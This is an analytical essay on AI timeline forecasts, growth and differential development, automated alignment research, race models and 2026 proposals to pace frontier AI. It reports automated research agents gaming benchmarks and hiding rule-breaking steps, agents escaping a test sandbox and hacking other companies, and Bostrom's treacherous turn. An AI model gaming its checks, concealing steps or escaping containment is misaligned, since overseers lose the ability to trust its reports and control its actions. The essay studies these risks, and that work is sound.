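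Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. Experts' dates were often 50 years apart. About a third of the experts' dates (21 of 62) fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, as did 13 of the 33 dates from non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. A date about 20 years away is convenient for the predictor because it makes the subject sound important but is unlikely to embarrass them during their present career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

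Armstrong and Sotala also explained why forecasts of AI are likely to be poor. People can often estimate how long a project will take if it needs only money and hard work, but not if it needs a new idea. They compared the second kind of estimate to guessing when mathematicians would solve a famous open problem.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake, however. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, they thought a spreadsheet column recorded whether the person making a prediction was an expert. It recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again. Researchers working specifically on AGI put 54% of their dates 10 to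 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. Both groups still chose that range more often than other ranges.

The database itself may be unrepresentative. MIRI had commissioned it, and Muehlhauser calculated that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also notes that people who volunteer a date in public tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys.

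In the best survey from the period, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and what would happen next. They ran the survey between November 2012 and May 2013 and published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In the table, the years and the chances of superintelligence are medians, and the chances of catastrophe are averages.

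| Group | Replies | Even chance of human-level AI by | Superintelligence within 2 years of that | Within 30 years of that | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
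| All | 170 of about 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

Overall, respondents gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075. These figures lean towards the views of people with a special interest in the subject, because two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The most cited researchers are probably a better guide to the profession, although only 29 of them replied. Their answers would have given safety researchers nearly four decades before human-level AI and, because they thought a fast takeoff unlikely, very probably more than two years after it. But they still gave existential catastrophe an 8% chance, which is not small for people with no particular reason to be alarmed.

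Müller and Bostrom also quote the 1972 survey's results on the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

More recent forecasts have mostly erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, a reader should have expected it to take six to 18 months.

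Todd includes his own mistakes. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for this was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Armstrong and Sotala were right that nobody can date this kind of insight, but these forecasts were too late, which hurts people who are counting on more time.

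Much of Todd's scorecard consists of test scores and revenue, which are not the same as human-level AI. Forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now were correct. Todd had also argued in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some stake in the outcome. Still, the founders of the field expected too much and the researchers of 2024 expected too little, so it is hard to justify adjusting today's forecasts in either direction. Someone who believed the 2013 median might reasonably have planned a 25-year programme of safety research, and half of that time has passed.

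### Would slower growth have helped?

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) thought Friendly AI (FAI) needed a long chain of insights, each building on the last, so adding people would not speed it up much. He thought the work of building an AI without reliable goals was easier to divide among many people, who could cobble it together from separate pieces, and would gain more from computing power.

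Economic growth pays for more researchers and computers, so on this argument it speeds up the dangerous work more than the safety work. Yudkowsky said he would rather live in a world where the default deadline was 2055 than 2035. He asked whether a good person should pass up chances to help the economy grow, and he was reluctant to publish his own ideas for increasing growth. He wasn't proposing that anyone sabotage the economy, since he expected such attempts to be risky and achieve very little.

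Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often wrote about AI risk, offered a slightly different argument in the comments, with invented numbers:

- AI without reliable goals takes 1,000 units of work and gets 10 units a year.
- Friendly AI takes 2,000 units of work and gets 1 unit a year.

In this example, the first AI arrives after 100 years if the economy does not grow, and after about 35 if the economy and both kinds of research grow by 5% a year. Safety research always gets a tenth as much work as AI does, so in either case it has received 100 units by then, a twentieth of what it needs. Slower growth alone therefore gets no more safety work done, but it gives people another 65 years in which they might change their priorities.

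The extra time matters if interest in safety grows independently of the economy. Suppose safety research starts at 1 unit a year but can grow at a different rate from the rest of the economy. To complete 2,000 units before the deadline, it has to grow by a little under 5% a year in the stagnant world and by about 17% a year in the growing one. Yudkowsky thought that any change of priorities would probably come from the small movement already worried about AI, which was growing faster than the economy. Another commenter, owencb, considered this the best argument against growth, but pointed out that it depends on how much the movement's growth speeds up when the economy's does. If a richer world also produces more donors and researchers who care about safety, the advantage of slow growth shrinks.

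Paul Christiano, then a graduate student in computer science, thought the whole argument was very unlikely to be right. He listed five claims that it needs:

1. The future depends mainly on whether the first advanced AI is Friendly.
2. That AI will come quite soon, and relevant work has already begun.
3. Success depends mainly on a theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable.
4. Such a theory is hard mainly because the work has to be done in sequence.
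5. A slightly larger economy this year noticeably changes how far people divide up AI research.

He gave each of these at most an even chance, and all five together less than 1%. Yudkowsky replied that a critic can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough supposedly necessary steps. Before the Moon landing, someone could have written a plausible list of requirements that included some that later proved unnecessary and left out other ways of getting there. This is a fair warning about the method, but it does little to answer doubts about the fifth claim, because the argument does need that one.

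Christiano also argued that growth was good in itself, because it helps people improve education, government and their own understanding more than it speeds up wars and accidents. A faster-growing world should therefore reach any given level of technology with fewer wars on the way. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how this would make AI go better. Christiano imagined someone deciding whether to run an AI or wait, and choosing correctly because people around them reasoned better. Yudkowsky answered that the decision would come at about the same level of science in either world, and that people in the faster-growing one would have had less time to think about it. Much of the disagreement came from their views on takeoff, since Christiano thought a sudden, local one was unlikely.

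Katja Grace disputed the claim that growth favours work done in parallel. If the population stays about the same size, growth means that each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do, in sequence, work that would have taken several people, each starting afresh. Self-driving cars, for instance, would give researchers more time to think. Growth would then favour the kind of research that Yudkowsky thought was hard to divide.

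Grace is right about growth that saves researchers' time, but AI research has not grown mainly in that way. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort on AI software has roughly tripled each year, while the world economy has grown by a few percent. Companies increased this effort by using more people and far more chips. In 2013, a commenter warned that research was such a small part of the economy that almost anything could affect it more than overall growth, and Yudkowsky agreed. This now looks like the best objection in the thread, because AI could have boomed even in a stagnant economy.

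### Speeding up one kind of research

Dai's example suggests that increasing safety research relative to AI would be a more direct solution than changing the pace of everything. To finish in time in the stagnant world, safety research needs 20 units a year instead of 1. Those 20 units are twice what AI gets, and the same two-to-one ratio works at any rate of growth. Trying to change this ratio is called differential development, which Bostrom had proposed for technology in general in 2002.

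Dai had applied the idea to AI in a 2012 post, *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*. On this view, any progress that brings the deadline forward without helping to solve the safety problem is bad, even if the project itself could never produce a dangerous machine. The argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Dai thought slow, steady progress towards losing control of the future was just as worrying as a sudden disaster.

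Commenters on that post raised several practical problems. Somebody who accepts the argument may still have no good way to act on it, because the field rewards impressive demonstrations and a researcher who avoids them will have less influence over the next generation. It is also hard to say where harmful progress begins. Dai, who had himself declined to co-author papers on decision theory, conceded that the same reasoning covers computer hardware and that a person working on AI could fairly ask why critics singled out AI. One sceptic doubted that safety work could come first, and compared doing so to designing secure online banking before the internet existed.

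Later experience has supported the banking objection. Much of today's safety research consists of experiments on language models, which nobody could have done in 2013, so progress in safety required some progress in AI. Safety work has also contributed to AI progress. Christiano and his colleagues intended their 2017 method of training AI on people's judgements as safety work, but it also helped to make language models popular, which brought much more money into AI.

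### AI systems as safety researchers

The newest version of differential development is to have AI do the safety research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents this as a way for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Karnofsky's plan to postpone the hardest problems relied on AI helping with safety research.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find ways to reduce ten faults that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, choose a method, write a short paper describing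 it, and then train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' own data, and a method failed if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

The agents reduced all ten faults. The gains carried over to a benchmark they had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted when another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation.

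The comparison with people is less secure. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours on ideas for fixing seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general ability. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them. Chen and colleagues see the comparison as evidence that AI can find many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct contest. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips that train the models, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

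These results count against part of Yudkowsky's 2013 argument. Safety work of this kind can be divided among many workers and benefits from more computing power, just as other AI research does. It is very different from the mathematical theory he had in mind. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments, making a particular system behave better, and conceptual research into what people should aim for and how to measure it. The agents did the first two, but people had already done the conceptual part by choosing the faults and benchmarks.

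*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a short LessWrong post, makes a similar point. Automating tasks with a clear score could free people for harder questions, such as which scores are worth raising and whether a safety method will still work on a smarter model. But AI companies are automating their ordinary research in the same way, so the post calls for more tests of safety research to help safety keep up. In Dai's terms, AI workers add to both totals, and safety gains on AI only if it gets a larger share of those workers or uses them better.

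Two tests of research judgement suggest that AI may currently help ordinary AI research more than safety research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and a limited amount of computing power, and had them design experiments that another AI carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score. Because the test had only eight tasks, the estimate of this advantage is imprecise, ranging from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores show no such acceleration.

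The models did much worse at judging safety proposals. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced safety researchers compared research proposals that Claude had written, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs on which they had strong preferences. Human researchers agree with the preferred answer an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing would average 50% and would do at least as well as Fable about once in 25 attempts, so this is weak evidence of any skill.

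However, TASTE measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which projects will succeed. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers published the following year. The proposals matched the broad directions of each field but fell far short on specific approaches. But a good idea that nobody published would score badly on this test.

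The difference between TasteVal and TASTE probably comes from how soon a bad idea can be detected, rather than from only one of them concerning safety. TasteVal gives the model a score to raise, so a bad idea soon produces a bad result. Choosing between two safety proposals may depend on how a future system will behave, which no present experiment can settle. Ordinary AI research also involves choices like this, but a company can usually find out within months whether its new model is better. In safety research, the answer may come too late to use.

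People also need to be able to trust what automated researchers report. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some concealed a step that broke the rules. A monitoring program could read the agents' code, and fixed benchmarks measured whether a method worked. Conceptual research has no such benchmarks, so people would have to judge the results themselves. Bowkis and colleagues, whom the paper cites, argue that an automated researcher can be dangerous on such tasks because people's judgement is flawed and they can miss its errors.

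## Races between developers and proposals to slow down

The fifth premise is that competition may make developers unwilling to wait for safety research, even if they agree it needs more time, because a less careful rival could finish first. Cade warned in 1966 that rival nations would hand power to machines for this reason, but he did not try to work out how much danger a race adds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a simple mathematical model for doing so.

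### A race in numbers

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI. It also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Three more numbers describe the race:

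- n is the number of teams.
- μ (mu) is the highest possible capability. A team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little.
- e is enmity, or how much teams mind losing to each other. At 0, a team doesn't care who builds a safe AI. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

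Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. A win is worth s, the chance that it ends well, so a team starting at complete safety gains 0.01. It also loses 0.005, because the chance of disaster rises by 0.01 in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain is twice the loss, so the team keeps cutting its safety until s is 0.5, where the two are equal. The other team reasons the same way. Both give up half their safety, neither is more likely to win than before, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

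With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so each has less to lose from the extra danger. Safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two teams and an enmity of only 0.5, an extra win is worth half as much, which is just low enough that a team gains nothing by cutting safety.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and it gives up just enough safety to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the runner-up has 0.6, and enmity is 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which is subtracted from its capability to give a score of 0.6. The runner-up could match this only by dropping every precaution, which would make a disaster certain. The leader therefore wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If the runner-up's capability were 0.85, the leader would choose a safety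 level of 0.05.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, averaged over all possible capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams nearly always does too, but it can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

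### Which assumptions matter

Nobody knows the real values of μ and e, so these percentages are not forecasts. The results also depend on the assumption that every precaution slows development. Some safety work improves a product, as training on people's judgements did for language models, so companies have commercial reasons to do it anyway.

The model also assumes, too hopefully, that a team can always achieve complete safety by going slowly enough. If the fourth premise is right and nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, a single team with no rivals could still cause a disaster.

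The teams also choose only once, and they can't watch each other, retaliate or sign an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that keep adjusting their speed, anywhere from a complete stop to full speed, while the danger depends on how far the leading AI is ahead of safety research. When the danger is in a middle range, racing and holding back can both be stable, so each firm will slow down if it expects the other to. Faster safety research and more patient firms make restraint easier to sustain, but a race can remain stable even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI can advance.

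*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar middle range. In a simplified version of its game, two players each commit to being always safe or always unsafe. If the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, the only stable outcome is that both are unsafe. Above about 92%, both are safe. In between, either outcome can last. The experiment found that falling behind pushed players towards unsafe development, whereas in the 2013 model with full knowledge it is the leader's risk-taking that matters.

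Knowledge of rivals can have the opposite effect when firms choose repeatedly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. This is consistent with the 2013 result, because a team in the 2013 model moves only once and can use what it knows about its rivals only to decide how much safety to give up. A firm that can respond later needs to know whether its rival is keeping its word. Since real companies release models every few months and watch each other closely, the 2013 paper is a poor argument for secrecy today.

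### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom found that the leader in earlier technological races was typically a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, for example, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. If takeoff lasts a week, even a lead of a few months would let the first project finish before the second began. If it lasts ten years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

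Faster progress widens the gap in capability between a leading developer and its rivals. Ord lists this among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Suppose two companies follow the same path four months apart, and their AI's ability doubles every year. The leader's AI is then about 1.26 times as capable as its rival's. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the same four months contain more than three doublings, and the leader's AI is about ten times as capable.

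The prospect of a decisive lead could be dangerous even if no one ever gains one. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that its rivals might take or threaten action to prevent this. A government could fear coming second even if it wasn't sure that a takeoff would be fast.

Hanson makes the main counter-argument, that insights leak and competitors catch up. Companies hire each other's staff, read each other's papers, and can train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Willison (2026) quotes Amodei calling for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", so Amodei evidently thinks copying helps competitors a good deal. An AI lead is also not the same as power over the world. Chan and colleagues point out that even a superhuman AI might have to wait for experiments, supply chains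 and permits, which would give others time to respond.

I think of these as good reasons to doubt a sudden takeover, but they depend on competitors having something to copy.

Half of the researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep their best models for internal use. If they do, outsiders will have less to distil, and fewer of them will know what is possible.

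Small leads also make the race more dangerous. In the 2013 model, when developers have full knowledge, the leader is reckless because the runner-up is close behind. A large lead gives a developer room to be careful, but may give it power that nobody can check.

### What people proposed around 2013

Kaj Sotala of MIRI and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected existing ideas in a 2013 survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. Besides technical methods, it covers what society could do, from doing nothing to giving up AGI.

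The mildest proposals concerned research norms. Review boards could examine risky AI projects, as they already do for experiments on people, and funders could favour safety research, which is a form of differential development. Such norms work best on academics who want grants and publications, since a university board has no authority over a company or a foreign army.

A ban would need much stronger enforcement. In 2013 it seemed possible that a small team could build a seed AI on ordinary computers, so enforcing it might have meant watching programmers all over the world. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered international mass surveillance, but thought it ethically troubling and unlikely to win political support if AGI were the only reason for it. Another proposal was to restrict computer hardware, which would have affected nearly everyone who used a computer.

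Secrecy was easier, and a few people, including Dai, practised it. Armstrong and colleagues saw a case for keeping knowledge secret when enmity was high or skill mattered a lot, but noted that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

They preferred to reduce enmity and the number of teams by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. The extreme version of this is a single international project, which Good had in 1962 wanted the United Nations to control. It would end the race if nobody stayed outside it, but whoever ran the project would have the decisive advantage that everyone feared. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the 2013 model to study a less drastic idea, in which companies promise to give away much of any enormous profits so that winning is worth less.

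### The call to pace the frontier

By 2026 the most advanced AI came from a few companies with huge data centres, which are much easier to monitor than programmers with ordinary computers. By then, some of the people asking for restraint ran those companies.

In June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier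 US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the open letter on its first day, including Amodei's. Within a week there were 1,324, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers wanted the means to slow AI development if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI supported the letter and said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

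In a "prisoner's dilemma", the term in Axios' headline, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone slowed down. Promises to slow down then mean little without enforcement. If the companies are instead in the middle range of the newer models, each would slow down if it trusted the others to do so, and inspections might be enough. The letter fits the second description a little better, but the companies gave up almost nothing by signing it.

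Amodei (2026) went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued for slowing down on the grounds that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared learning from those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

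The White House responded on 29 September with a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official name for AI. The accord includes outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, and Amodei called it only a start.

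### A wait of 60 to 90 days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law for leading AI companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

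The proposed 90-day wait directly increases generation time, the length of each round of improvement. It would make a six-month round about 50% longer. If AI later shortened the round to one month, the same wait would make it four times as long. The rule therefore has more effect as recursive self-improvement speeds up, and it stops the rounds from shrinking towards zero. But the previous model can keep working during the wait, and a company could try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the last.

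Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that even if the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from very wide ranges, and they depend on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

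Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In Lifland's model, this postponement amounts to a delay of only two or three days because other research continues. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the short wait to pressure from investors to keep up in the race. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. Its choice is some evidence for the fifth premise, since its chief executive recommends 60 days but the company adopted only 14 when acting alone.

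### Too little, or a way to keep rivals out

Many of the sharpest critics think Amodei is asking for far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises an earlier comparison of AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow down to 50. After seeing the 14-day figure, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. If models reach a dangerous level after six more generations, 14-day waits, one per generation, add up to just 12 weeks.

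Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. The two disagree most about how much safety work is left. Lifland thinks it needs many years, while Amodei hopes that one or two years would greatly reduce the risk.

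In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's whole strategy, which Amodei calls a race to the top. A leading company with good safety practices is meant to put pressure on others to copy them. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz argues that this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's practices are badly inadequate.

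Other critics suspect the companies of serving themselves. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. The term describes an industry bending regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way for developers to gain time without giving up their commercial advantage. Chan and colleagues also warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one.

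But parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. The waiting period would apply to whoever has the most capable models, which includes Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and says that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking legal protection might prefer something like Representative Liccardo's bill, which would protect companies from liability under state law for models that meet the best industry practices.

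Three larger proposals were before Congress in early December, according to the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act is the closest to Amodei's plan. It would place government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will increase 32-fold in that time.

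The government has already intervened without such a law. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, it relied on powers not designed for advanced AI and gave the company no due process, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

### Washington and Beijing

None of these bills would bind China. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Voice of America, the US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement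 from the talks mentioned this.

A channel for incidents could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it may build some of the trust that Armstrong and colleagues recommended. It does not limit how fast either country develops AI. A limit would require a way to check compliance, and Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare the tools for this before any agreement exists. Without an agreement, the United States can slow down on its own only for as long as its lead lasts. That lead might be long enough for Amodei's wait, which Lifland estimates at about two months, but not for the many years that Lifland thinks safety research needs.

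## Which later arguments for catastrophe depend on speed

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how far to slow AI down, but both treat speed as a large part of the danger. Most people who worried about AI in 2013 would have agreed. Since then, several writers have argued that AI could end in catastrophe even if it improved slowly, and some of their arguments don't require an intelligence explosion.

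### Bostrom's book

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in the summer of 2014, is the fullest version of the 2013 argument. The case for catastrophe at its centre combines three claims:

1. The first superintelligence might get so far ahead that it has a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It could have almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Almost any final goal would give it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources (the convergent drives).

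If all three claims are true, one machine could decide the future, and it might pursue a goal that nobody would have chosen. Only the first claim depends on a fast takeoff. Bostrom did not rule out a slow one, but he thought an AI might pass through the whole human range of intelligence quickly because that range is narrow. He thought the difference between a village idiot and Einstein was probably smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence.

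Other parts of the book hardly depend on speed. Bostrom gave the name "treacherous turn" to an older worry, that an AI with bad goals might behave well until it was strong enough to act on them. This could take ten years or ten days, as long as the AI could hide what it wanted. He also described a world with many competing AIs and no single winner, where copying a digital worker costs so little that wages fall below what people need to live on.

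Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed Bostrom's book favourably but thought it hardly settled whether a takeoff would be rapid. He reported Hanson's usual objection that innovation is spread across many people, along with two others. Katja Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve much faster, whereas Bostrom's growth equation assumes that more effort brings more progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, suspected that AI research might stall because the problems get exponentially harder. He suggested that the same limit might explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than people, are not superintelligent.

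The whales are weak evidence, since evolution did not select them for anything like research. But in Yudkowsky's scenarios the intelligence explosion fizzles when difficulty grows exponentially, and Bostrom had no measurements to rule that out. Bengio concluded that nobody knew enough to make more than informed guesses. Eleven years later he co-authored the best-known warning about an intelligence explosion.

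### How the worry reached the public

In May 2014, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a newspaper article that used the release of a Hollywood film to warn readers about AI. Hawking was probably the most famous scientist alive, and Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI. Tegmark and Wilczek were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

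Hawking and colleagues began with visible progress, such as self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the assistants on people's phones. None of these machines could help design its successor, so they had little bearing on Good's argument. For the longer term, Hawking and colleagues cited Good and called an "explosive transition" possible. They also made a comparison that does not depend on such a transition. If aliens sent a message that they would arrive in a few decades, people would not simply wait for them.

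The next public statement, an open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), left out the intelligence explosion. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group that Tegmark had helped to found, published it after holding a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. The institute's announcement, Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), attributed the timing to "rapid progress in AI", but the letter's signers agreed only that AI research was "progressing steadily". They asked for research to make AI systems do what people want, and did not mention superintelligence. A longer document attached to the letter lists an intelligence explosion among possible research topics.

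The cautious wording let people sign for different reasons. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 researchers on 11 January, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and all three founders of DeepMind. The list later passed 11,000 names. The signatories also included Bengio; Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto group had built the image-recognition network of 2012; and Eric Horvitz, who had set up the sceptical AAAI panel. Their signatures are good evidence that safety research had become respectable, but not that they expected a fast takeoff.

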